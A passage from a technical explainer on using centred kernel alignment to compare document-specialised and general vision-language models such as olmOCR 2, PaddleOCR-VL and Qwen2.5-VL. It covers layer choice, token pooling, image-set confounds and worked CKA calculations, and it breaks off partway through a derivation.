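# Comparing specialised and general vision-language models with centred kernel alignment (CKA)

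## Specialised and general vision-language models and their internal representations

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and, in most current designs, produces text. VLMs can caption photographs, answer questions about charts and transcribe scanned pages. General VLMs are trained for many tasks, while specialised ones are trained mainly for one, such as reading documents or medical images. Both kinds can give similar answers about the same image, but this doesn't show whether they process it in the same way. One way to check is to give both models the same images, record the numbers each computes internally, and measure how closely the two sets of numbers match in which images they represent as similar. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA).

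### One page through a model

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a VLM into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them, here called the connector. Qwen2.5-VL, a family of general VLMs from Alibaba, has these three parts. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives enough detail to follow a page through the version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The example used here is a scanned page 1,288 pixels tall and 1,008 pixels wide.

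The model first cuts the page into 92 rows of 72 patches, or 6,624 in all, each 14 by 14 pixels. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,280 numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 processing steps called layers. Each layer uses an operation called attention to update every vector with information from others, and the set of vectors stays the same size. In 28 of the layers, attention is limited to windows of 112 by 112 pixels. Only the other four let a patch of the heading and a patch of a footnote affect each other.

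The connector then joins each block of four neighbouring patches into a single vector of 3,584 numbers, the width that the language model uses. The page is now a sequence of 1,656 tokens, the units that the language model processes. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token is a square of the page 28 pixels across. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors enter the context like the vector of any other token. They pass through 28 more layers together with the user's instruction, and the model then assigns a probability to each of the roughly 150,000 entries in its vocabulary. The software picks one entry, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the transcription is complete.

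The newer Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The Granite family uses a variant, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026). So layer 3 of one VLM may not be equivalent to layer 3 of another, even when both have an encoder, a connector and a language model.

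Activations are the numbers that a network computes for a particular input, unlike its parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. One language-model layer holds nearly six million activations for the image tokens of this page. To compare pages, researchers usually want one vector per page, so "representation" here means the vector of activations that a given layer produces for a given input. In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit that records the output of any layer in a range of open models. In their experiments, they average over all tokens to get a single vector, which loses some information about where things were on the page. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models that a company offers only through a paid interface.

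### What makes a model a specialist

Optical character recognition (OCR), the transcription of text in images, provides a convenient pair of models to compare. In *olmOCR 2*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) fine-tuned (continued training) Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of the model just described, on 267,962 pages from PDF files. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,186 further pages, in which a program rewarded each transcription according to the share of automatic checks it passed, such as whether a given phrase appears or a table cell is in the right place. On olmOCR-Bench, their benchmark for English-language documents, the specialised model scores 82.4 and the general model 65.5. The two models have the same layers and widths and differ only in the values of their parameters.

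The 17 points do not measure how much the model changed internally. The first olmOCR gained 4.6 points on the same benchmark when its developers changed only how the software samples words from the model's probabilities. The general model, Qwen2.5-VL, had also already been trained to read documents, since Alibaba's training data included OCR and a large synthetic corpus of documents. "General" means that reading documents is one of the model's several skills.

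A developer can also build a specialist separately. In *PaddleOCR-VL*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the model of that name by joining the vision encoder of Keye-VL, a different VLM, to a small language model, ERNIE-4.5-0.3B, with a randomly initialised connector. They trained the whole model on 29 million image-text pairs, then on 2.7 million examples of text, tables, formulas and charts. GLM-OCR has its own vision encoder, with 0.4 billion parameters, and its own language model, with 0.5 billion. *GLM-OCR Technical Report* (Duan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists general image-text data in the early training stages, and only the last two stages are limited to document tasks. Both specialists had a good deal of general training before they specialised, so a resemblance to a general model may date from that period.

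Small specialists of this kind do very well. On a benchmark of scanned, warped and badly lit pages, *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) reports a score of 93.19 for its 0.9-billion-parameter model and 86.92 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Part of this advantage may come from outside the VLM. In the original PaddleOCR-VL, as in GLM-OCR's document parsing, a separate layout model first divides the page into regions, and the VLM transcribes them one at a time. Still, the eightyfold difference in size suggests that the specialist may work differently inside. It could equally do what the general model does and omit the rest.

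### Comparing relations instead of numbers

Comparing two models' activations one by one on the same page requires vectors of the same length, because otherwise some numbers in the longer vector have no counterpart in the shorter one. The language models in the Qwen2.5-VL family use vectors of 2,048, 3,584 or 8,192 numbers depending on size, and *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives 2,560 and 3,840 for two sizes of Google's Gemma.

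Vectors of equal length still cannot be compared number by number, because the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Nothing makes two training runs from different random starting values produce the same order. One network may also use many neurons to represent what another represents with one. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) states that there is no natural correspondence between the hidden neurons of different networks. A fine-tuned model is a partial exception because it starts with its parent's neurons in the same order, and olmOCR 2 may well have kept much of that order. A comparison of PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen cannot rely on such a shared order.

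The way round this is to compare relations between inputs. Suppose that two toy models produce these representations of three pages:

| Page | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Invoice 2 | 3, 1 | −1, 0, 3 |
| Letter | 0, 3 | −3, 0, 0 |

The two models' vectors have little in common when compared entry by entry, and they differ in their number of dimensions. Within each model, the similarity of two pages can be measured by the dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries of their vectors and adding up the results. In model A, the dot product is 9 for the two invoices, 0 for the first invoice and the letter, and 3 for the second invoice and the letter. Model B gives the same three values, and its pages have the same arrangement as model A's, but rotated.

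The table of similarities between every pair of inputs is called a Gram matrix. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so 300 pages give a 300 by 300 table however wide the model is. CKA takes one table from each model, centres both to remove whatever all the pages have in common, and scores their agreement from 0 to 1. The toy models would score 1. But the score doesn't show which features of the pages the similarities are based on. If the invoices in a test set all happen to be sparse and the letters dense, a model that sorts pages by document type and one that sorts them by the amount of ink can produce very similar tables.

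### From brain recordings to network layers

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty earlier. Brain scanners record small volumes of tissue, electrodes record single cells, and computer models of vision have their own units, and nobody knows which of these correspond. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed computing a table for each brain or model of how dissimilar its responses to each pair of stimuli are, then comparing the tables instead of the activity patterns themselves. Such a table captures "what distinctions between stimuli are emphasized" in a representation (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, 2014). The method spread to comparisons between people, between species, and between brains and artificial networks.

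Laakso and Cottrell had published on representational similarity in neural systems in 2000, but by the late 2010s a popular way to compare artificial networks was canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of neurons in one network that rise and fall together with weighted sums in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) found a basic fault in this method in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It ignores rotations of a representation, as it should, but it also ignores any stretching along particular directions. They proved that a measure with this property cannot tell representations apart when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. With 300 pages and 3,584 numbers per page, the score would carry no information.

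They addressed this with CKA, which they adopted from earlier work on kernel methods in machine learning. CKA is unaffected by rotation and overall scale, but it is affected by uneven stretching. To test it, they trained ten image classifiers with identical architecture from different random starting values. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same position. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and 15.1 per cent for the best variant of canonical correlation.

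The 99.3 per cent result came from small convolutional networks. When Kornblith and colleagues ran the same check on Transformers, the architecture behind the language models in today's VLMs, every measure did tolerably well and linear CKA had no special advantage. This second result has had less influence than the first. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to a version of the neuroscientists' representational similarity analysis that corrects for correlations within the tables.

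### The question and what depends on it

Training for one task could produce a different internal organisation or reuse a common one, and olmOCR 2's behaviour is compatible with both. Fine-tuning might have rearranged how the model groups pages, so that layout and tables count for more than before. Or it might have left the grouping almost unchanged and mainly altered how the last layers turn it into text.

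Two models can be similar at some depths and different at others. Kornblith and colleagues compared classifiers trained on two different image collections and found that the early layers were similar but the later ones were not. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that networks trained on the same three tasks clustered by architecture when compared for similarity, so a difference between PaddleOCR-VL and a Qwen model could come from their architectures rather than from specialisation in documents. *Low-Dimensional Document Structure Subspaces in Specialized vs. Emergent OCR Models*, by Bouwens, is so far the only direct comparison for OCR, and it reported CKA above 0.90 for every pair among two specialised models and one general model.

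People who see a high CKA score may be tempted to infer universality, the larger claim that separately trained models arrive at the same internal structure. Versions of this claim range from models sharing a few features to models arranging everything in the same way. The best-known recent version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable.

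The narrower question also matters in practice, because researchers learn nearly everything they know about the inside of VLMs from one model or a handful. They often use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's representations to test what information they contain. Sheta and colleagues trained probes to answer questions about simple rendered objects, such as their colour or shape. Probes trained on representations from Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect on many kinds of question, but those trained on LLaVA-1.5-7B's did only slightly better than control probes trained on shuffled answers. All three are general models, so such findings do not automatically carry over even from one general model to another. Each specialist needs its own study unless specialists keep the organisation of the models they came from. If they do, researchers could expect a probe that works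 on Qwen2.5-VL to work on olmOCR 2, perhaps after some retraining.

The same goes for explanations of how a model does something. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues identified particular attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens, as responsible for recognising text in images. If the same heads did this in a fine-tuned OCR model, researchers would save much work and know where to start correcting its reading errors. But even an explanation that holds in two models with different designs may apply at different depths in each. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied three families of VLMs, comparing the activations for images containing text with those for the same images after the text had been painted out. In Qwen's models, the language model was most sensitive to the missing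 text about halfway through its layers, at least for text in photographed scenes. The position of this peak depends on how a family feeds the image into its language model.

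## Choosing the models, layers and images

Studying what training on documents does to a VLM requires comparing the specialised model with a second one. This can be the general model it was trained from, another specialist trained from that same model, or a model developed separately. CKA can be computed for any of these pairs, but specialisation is never the only difference between the two models.

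### Three comparisons and their confounds

| Models compared | Example | Differences besides specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist and its own base | olmOCR 2 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Amount of training; prompt and image size, unless the researcher fixes them |
| Two specialists from one base | olmOCR 2 and a medical model fine-tuned from the same checkpoint | Each developer's data and training method; prompt and image size |
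| Models with unrelated origins | PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Size, vision encoder, language model, all training data, prompt, the way the software cuts up the page |

Comparing a specialist with its own base model (a matched comparison) leaves the fewest alternative explanations for a difference. If olmOCR 2 and Qwen2.5-VL receive the same pixels and the same instruction, any score below 1 comes from the extra training, so the score measures how far fine-tuning moved the model. Because the two models were identical before that training, a high score is the default and can't be evidence that models converge. The comparison also can't separate the effect of training on documents from the effect of further training of any kind.

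A second specialist from the same base helps with this. If two document models each score 0.85 against their base and 0.95 against each other, they have probably changed in similar ways, which suggests that the task shaped the change. But if a medical model from the same base also scores 0.95 against them, the change has little to do with documents. The shared base keeps all of these scores high, so the useful information is in the differences between them.

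Only models with unrelated origins can show convergence from different starting points, but they're also the hardest to interpret, because any of the differences in the table could cause a low score. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared small language models using bias-corrected CKA. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters reached 0.914 at their best-matching layers, while four pairs from different families reached only 0.18 to 0.22. A score for PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen therefore needs a reference, such as the score for two general VLMs with unrelated origins. If PaddleOCR-VL is no further from Qwen than another general model is, specialisation has had no visible effect.

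A high CKA score between two unrelated document models has more than one possible cause. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, treat overlap in training data and overlap in tasks as separate possible causes. Two document models share a task, and their developers may well have collected some of the same public PDF files.

Because CKA needs activations, outsiders are also limited to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. VLM-Lens, a toolkit by Sheta and colleagues, supports 16 base VLMs and more than 30 variants. The user writes a configuration file that names the model, prompt, image folder and layers, and the software saves the results in a database. The paper lists Qwen2-VL but not Qwen2.5-VL or PaddleOCR-VL, so comparing those two with VLM-Lens would require writing a new module for each.

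### Which layer to compare with which

When two models have the same layers, the simplest method is to pair each layer with its counterpart at the same position. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, pairs the layers of different checkpoints this way and reports the average score. An average can hide a change confined to a few layers. If 27 of olmOCR 2's 28 language-model layers scored 0.99 against Qwen2.5-VL and the last one scored 0.30, the mean would still be 0.97. Plotting the score for each layer would reveal the drop. The vision encoder needs a separate plot because, if its parameters were not changed during fine-tuning, all its layers score 1 on identical images and raise any average that includes them.

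For models of different depth, researchers can pair layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of 28 with layer 9 of 18. This assumes that both models reach the same stage of processing at the same relative depth, which Steinberg and Gal's results on text in images give reason to doubt. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, found a more extreme mismatch between vision-only and language-only models. Using 1,000 captioned photographs, they tested how well a regression could predict one model's activations from the other's. Early layers of the language models could predict late layers of the vision models, while early vision layers predicted every language layer poorly. Two VLMs are more alike than a vision-only and a language-only model, but a specialist with a small language model may still reach a given stage earlier or later than a large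 general one.

Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other avoids having to assume which layers correspond. With 28 and 18 layers, this gives 504 scores, which a researcher can display as a map. Reducing the map to one number is harder, because the highest score and the mean can differ widely. In the LessWrong post, the Llama pair's highest score was 0.914 and its mean was 0.605. For Llama-1B and Pythia-1.4B, the highest was 0.208, about four times the mean of 0.053. The highest of 504 scores is also high partly because it was picked from so many. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, report that greater model width and depth can also inflate common similarity measures.

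### Which tokens stand for the image

Turning the example page's 1,656 vectors into a single one is called pooling.

One option is to keep only the last token. In most VLMs, each token in the language model receives information only from earlier tokens, so only the last one can draw on the whole page and the whole instruction. The model also uses this token to predict its first word of output. For an OCR specialist, that word is probably the start of the transcription, so the last token may group pages by how they begin. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found last-token pooling unstable and dependent on the model, whereas averaging the tokens and taking the maximum of each entry across tokens behaved similarly to each other.

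Averaging dilutes signals that are active in only a few tokens, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). On a page, such a signal could come from a signature or a page number. Taking the maximum preserves these signals but is more sensitive to outliers. When the study tested text about companies' environmental, social and governance records, the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum for the other two. No method is best in general, and the choice can change the score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compared text generated by language models with the representations of a vision model, DINOv2. The average over the generated tokens agreed with DINOv2 better than any single token did, and agreement rose as more tokens were included.

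Page size can also affect the comparison. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) finds that the similarity of two averaged vectors depends on how many tokens went into them. Larger pages have more image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, so CKA on averaged vectors might pick up differences in page size in the same way. Resizing every page to the same dimensions would remove the problem. A matched comparison can also avoid averaging. The same page fills the same 1,656 positions in olmOCR 2 and in its base, so a researcher can compare the two models position by position.

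Some vision encoders add a class token, an extra vector that summarises the image. For their vision models, He and colleagues used this token, and for their language models they averaged the tokens. The Qwen2.5-VL encoder has only patch vectors, so a comparison with an encoder that has a class token should average the patch vectors in both, because otherwise part of the difference comes from the pooling.

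The prompt also matters, because specialists often expect a particular instruction. *VLA-Trace* uses neutral descriptions of the form "A photo of..." instead of robot commands, and it averages image tokens, text tokens and all tokens separately. Putting the instruction after the page also prevents it from affecting the image tokens, provided each token receives information only from earlier ones. This doesn't work for models such as PaliGemma, in which image and instruction tokens affect each other.

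### The same models on different images

A CKA score compares two models on a particular set of images. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states formally that a score from a finite sample certifies only the sampled representations, unless the sample is rich enough to determine the rest. The choice of images can even matter more than the choice of model. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from three general VLMs, using stimuli from several sources. Scores ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 between different models with the same source, and from 0.69 to 0.98 between different sources within the same model. High scores come easily with only six vectors, but the contrast is still clear.

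*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It covers 64 vision models with 12 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Of these, 30 were trained on images with category labels (supervised), 14 to match images with their captions (image-text), and 20 on images alone, for instance by filling in hidden patches (self-supervised). The 23 image sets included everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft, satellite images, retinas and tissue samples, but no document pages.

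For each image set, they computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models, using at most 10,000 images. They then tested whether pairs of models that are more alike than others on one set, such as photographs of pets, are also more alike on another, such as satellite images. For every pair of image sets, they correlated the 2,016 scores from one with the 2,016 from the other. The mean correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

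So the ordering of pairs mostly carries over, but the scores may not, because two sets can correlate perfectly even when all the scores on one are much lower. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that pairwise similarities rarely transfer from one dataset to another. Pairs with middling average scores varied the most across sets, so a score of 0.5 on one set is an especially poor predictor of the score on another. Results on the two medical sets and the aircraft set were inconsistent with those on almost all the others, so ordinary photographs may be a poor basis for judging a specialised medical model.

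Training objective had the most influence on how consistent similarities were across image sets, while architecture and size had less. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent, and those between image-text and supervised models the least. Image-text models had the highest scores among themselves, especially on natural images. Many VLMs take their vision encoders from image-text training, so two such encoders may score high on photographs whatever their VLMs specialise in. The objective was partly confounded with the data, since only image-text models had trained on the largest collections. But the pattern held when the researchers repeated the analysis with six reference models chosen to vary the objective while holding architecture and size steady.

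Ciernik and colleagues also ran a small experiment relevant to specialised models. They used four supervised architectures, each with one version trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, and another trained on Places365, which contains only scenes. Similarities among the scene models were more consistent across image sets than similarities among the ImageNet models. They suggest that a narrow domain leaves fewer possible solutions, so models may converge on a specialised solution rather than a general picture of the world. But four models make only six pairs, and because the experiment measured consistency, it didn't establish that the scene models were more similar to each other.

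### When categories produce the score

*Dogs aren't Cars*, which draws on winning entries to a challenge at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that the images matter so much because CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. When a set contains many categories, agreement about categories dominates, and any two competent classifiers will look alike.

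The algebra is short. Write each image's representation as the mean of its category plus the image's deviation from that mean. Stacked in tables with one row per image, this is X = M + W, where M holds the category means and W the deviations. The Gram matrix XXᵀ is then

MMᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ + WWᵀ.

If the categories lie far apart, MMᵀ is by far the largest term. Suppose this term is identical for two models and accounts for 90 per cent of the sum of squared entries in each centred matrix. If the remaining terms have no similarity, CKA is still 0.90, although the two models represent the differences between images within a category in entirely different ways. If all the images belong to one category, every row of M is the same, so centring removes M and leaves only WWᵀ.

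A challenge at Re-Align, a workshop on representational alignment, included a track that asked entrants to select from two photograph collections the 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would disagree most, measured as 1 minus the mean CKA. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning entry, which used only images of dogs and their wild relatives and scored 0.554, equivalent to a mean CKA of about 0.45. The paper's proposed explanation is that convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters, group dogs by texture and background, while vision transformers group them by pose and outline.

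The entrants got 0.45 after a long search through 6,250 dog photographs for the 1,000 that lowered CKA most. An ordinary collection of dog photographs wouldn't score this low, but they report no score for a random sample. The photographs still fall into categories, covering 118 breeds and 7 wild species, and many of the models had learned to tell these apart as separate classes. The runner-up scored 0.550, but the leaderboard doesn't list the images it used.

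Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* gives better evidence on the number of categories. It covers the other track, in which entrants picked the 20 models with the highest mean CKA on a hidden set of images. Before submitting, the entrants scored their selections on 500 images from each of two public sets, one with 10 easily distinguished classes and one with 100.

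| Twenty models | 10 classes | 100 classes | Hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed designs, chosen for their score on the 10 classes | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Transformers, chosen by hand | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Attention-based models, chosen on both public sets | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Mostly convolutional networks of related design | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Every selection of models scored higher on 10 classes than on 100. One fell from 0.96 to 0.75, partly because its models were picked for their score on the 10 classes, but the transformers chosen by hand fell by a similar amount. The change in classes doesn't fully explain the fall, since the transformers rose again on the hidden set. The entrants attribute this to the low resolution of the images in the 100-class set.

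Using images from many categories doesn't guarantee a high CKA score either. In Re-Align's *Maximally Disagreeing Images CKA-Weighted Multi-Scale Divergence for Red Team Stimulus Selection*, 20 models had a mean CKA of only 0.087 on 2,048 images from across ImageNet. The entrants had picked these models for their dissimilarity and used a bias-corrected estimator, which gives lower values, but agreement on categories still can't have dominated the score. In some respects, the mix of categories makes little difference. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) scores each image by how similarly a group of models represents it. The scores for bird images when the method was fitted to birds alone were highly correlated with their scores when it was fitted to many categories.

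*Dogs aren't Cars* also claims that the models with the least capacity align most. In Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the winning selection consisted mainly of small convolutional networks and had a mean CKA of 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the challenge's baseline. The entrants' all-transformer selection reached only 0.49 and 0.39 on trial images, although they had expected transformers to win. They argue that small models lack the capacity to develop distinctive representations, so they rely on the signal that any classifier needs.

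The evidence for that reading is thin. The winners never submitted their transformers, and another team's transformers scored 0.70 on the hidden set. A selection of larger convolutional networks reached 0.736, close to the score of the small ones. The winning set also contains VGG-11, an old design with more than 130 million parameters. Ciernik and colleagues cite earlier work in which otherwise identical networks became more similar as they grew wider, which suggests the opposite. Size may well affect CKA, but nobody yet knows in which direction for VLMs. A comparison of a specialist with 0.9 billion parameters and a general model with 72 billion should therefore also include a general model of about the specialist's size.

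### A checklist for the image sets

A comparison of a document specialist with a general model needs a separate score for each of these:

- Pages of many kinds, such as articles, forms and receipts, preferably ones that neither developer used in training.
- Images from outside the specialist's domain, such as photographs without text. In a matched comparison, a score that is lower on pages than on photographs suggests a change tied to documents, while equally low scores suggest a general drift.
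- Pages of a single kind, for instance invoices with similar layouts and similar amounts of ink, so that the models can't agree merely by telling invoices from letters.
- The same pages with the text painted out. If the score hardly moves, the agreement may rest on layout and not on anything the models read. He and colleagues used a similar check on photographs: greyscale hardly affected the agreement between vision and language models, but removing the objects or the background reduced it.

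Each set also has to be large enough that a second sample would give nearly the same score. Ciernik and colleagues needed about 10,000 ImageNet images for linear CKA. A set of invoices may need fewer images because it's less varied, and comparing scores across repeated subsets is an easy way to check.

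## Computing CKA and what it weights most

Computing linear CKA takes a few lines of code once the researcher has chosen the images, the layers and a way of pooling tokens. But the formula weights some directions of a representation far more than others, so two models can score above 0.9 even if they share little beyond one strong feature.

### From activations to a score

The researcher runs the same n images through both models and stacks each model's vectors into a matrix. Matrix X, for the first model, has one row per image and one column per vector entry. Matrix Y, for the second model, lists the images in the same order but may have a different number of columns.

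The next step, centring, subtracts from each column its mean over the images, so that every column sums to zero. The score is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The superscript ᵀ means the rows and columns are swapped. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of a column of Y and a column of X, so it is large when those two features rise and fall together across the images. The numerator sums the squares of these entries over all pairs of features, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

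Four pages are enough for a calculation by hand:

| Page | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice, stamped, in colour | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Invoice, unstamped, in grey | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Letter, stamped, in grey | −2, 1 | −2, −1 |
| Letter, unstamped, in colour | −2, −1 | −2, 1 |

In both models, the first number encodes the type of page. The second number encodes whether the page is stamped in model A, and whether it is in colour in model B. Three contrasts represent these features: u1 = (1, 1, −1, −1) separates invoices from letters, u2 = (1, −1, 1, −1) separates stamped from unstamped pages, and u3 = (1, −1, −1, 1) separates colour from grey. Model A's columns are 2u1 and u2, and model B's are 2u1 and u3. The dot product of any two different contrasts is 0, and the dot product of each contrast with itself is 4.

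Every column already sums to zero, so no centring is needed. The only nonzero entry of YᵀX is 2u1 · 2u1 = 16, so the numerator is 16² = 256. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 16 and 4, so its norm is √(16² + 4²) = √272, and YᵀY has the same norm. CKA is therefore 256/272 = 16/17, or about 0.94.

Yet the only information the two models share is the type of page. The colour can't be recovered from model A's numbers, nor the stamp from model B's. If both models represented the type only as strongly as their other property, with u1 in place of 2u1, CKA would be 16/32, or 0.5, even though the amount of shared information would be the same.

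### The same score from tables of similarities

The Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ give the same result. Kornblith and colleagues start from the identity that multiplying the matching entries of K and L and adding up the products gives ‖YᵀX‖². In the example, both matrices have 5 on the diagonal and 3 for the pair of invoices and the pair of letters. In model A, an invoice and a letter have a similarity of −3 if they agree on the stamp and −5 if they don't. In model B, colour determines which of these values they have. The products add up to 256, and the squared entries of each matrix add up to 272, as before. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, each read as one long vector.

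The general version uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are statistically independent:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L)).

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. H is the centring matrix, with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere. Multiplying a table by H on both sides subtracts its row and column means. The factor (n − 1)² cancels in CKA.

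Centring makes a large difference. Suppose one model has the column u2, another has u3, and both also have a column in which every page scores 10. The constant column doesn't distinguish the pages, and u2 and u3 are uncorrelated, so the score is 0 with centring, but it would be above 0.999 without it. According to *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025), Cortes and colleagues introduced the centred version in 2012 because shifts in the mean affect the older, uncentred one.

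The choice of which form to compute depends on memory. For 300 pages and vectors of 3,584 numbers, a Gram matrix has 90,000 entries and XᵀX has nearly 13 million. For 10,000 images and vectors of 1,280 numbers, XᵀX is smaller, with 1.6 million entries against the Gram matrix's 100 million. When even the activations don't fit in memory, researchers can average HSIC over batches of 256 images. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) describes this method. It uses an unbiased estimator of HSIC, as debiased CKA does, so the expected result doesn't depend on batch size.

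Because CKA is written in terms of K and L, it can use other measures of how similar two images are. Linear CKA uses the dot product. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two representations. It equals 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, and researchers usually set σ to a fraction of the median distance between images. With a small fraction, only close neighbours count as similar. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and nearly everyone since has used the linear one.

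A narrow RBF kernel also needs more data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues needed 30,000 images for stable scores when the kernel's bandwidth was a fifth of the median distance, three times as many as for linear CKA. They also found that the narrow kernel was more sensitive to which images were sampled.

### Which changes leave the score alone

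Rotating a representation or reordering its neurons doesn't change CKA, because both preserve every dot product between images. Scaling the whole representation doesn't change CKA either, because the scale cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. A model C with the columns u1 and 2u2 contains the same two properties as model A, the type of page and the stamp, but weights the stamp more heavily than the type of page. Its CKA with model A is 8/17, about 0.47, which is half the 0.94 that model A scores with a model that shares only one of these properties.

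There is a good argument that a similarity measure should ignore such stretching. The next layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W. If an invertible matrix M turns X into XM, a layer with weights M⁻¹W produces the same output. Models A and C could therefore give identical answers to every question about the four pages. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores the stretching and gives the same score for X and XM.

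Kornblith and colleagues rejected invariance to invertible linear transformations partly because they proved that a measure with this invariance can't distinguish between wide representations. This is because, when 300 pages have linearly independent vectors of 3,584 numbers in both models, some invertible matrix turns one model's X exactly into the other's Y.

Their other reason is that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so a network with stretched activations would learn differently. Networks trained from different random starting values also develop similar large components. Distances between images depend mainly on these components and have proved useful, for example in software that transfers the style of one picture to another. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that the relative variation along different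 directions is information that a measure should keep.

The layer-matching test on convolutional networks in "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" supports using linear CKA, which almost always identified the corresponding layer. The two plain versions of CCA did so in only 1.4 and 10.6 per cent of cases, and HSIC, which is CKA without the normalisation, in 22.2 per cent. CKA with an RBF kernel matched linear CKA when the bandwidth was 0.8 of the median distance, but its accuracy fell to 80.6 per cent at 0.2.

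The same test on Transformers is more relevant to VLMs, and its results depended on where in the layer the activations came from. The closest equivalent of a VLM layer's output is the activations after the step that adds a sublayer's result back to its input. There, linear CKA identified the right sublayer in 73.6 per cent of cases, one version of CCA in 95.2 per cent, and CKA with an RBF kernel in 98.1 per cent. After an earlier step that rescales each feature, linear CKA did better than CCA, with 95.6 against 87.8 per cent. Because the results are mixed, it makes sense to run CKA with an RBF kernel as well, which takes little extra computation.

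### Why large directions dominate

The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 follow from a decomposition that Kornblith and colleagues gave in the same paper. A principal component is a direction in activation space, and the components come in order of how much of the variation between images each carries. The positions of the n images along one component form a list of n numbers. Let aᵢ be this list for component i of X, rescaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the sum of its squares before rescaling, which is proportional to the variance. Let bⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for component j of Y. Each Gram matrix is then a weighted sum with one term per component:

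XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ and YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼ bⱼbⱼᵀ.

Multiplying the matching entries of aᵢaᵢᵀ and bⱼbⱼᵀ and adding up gives (aᵢ·bⱼ)². The components of a single model are at right angles to each other, so the squared norm of XXᵀ is just the sum of the λᵢ². Putting these into the formula for CKA gives
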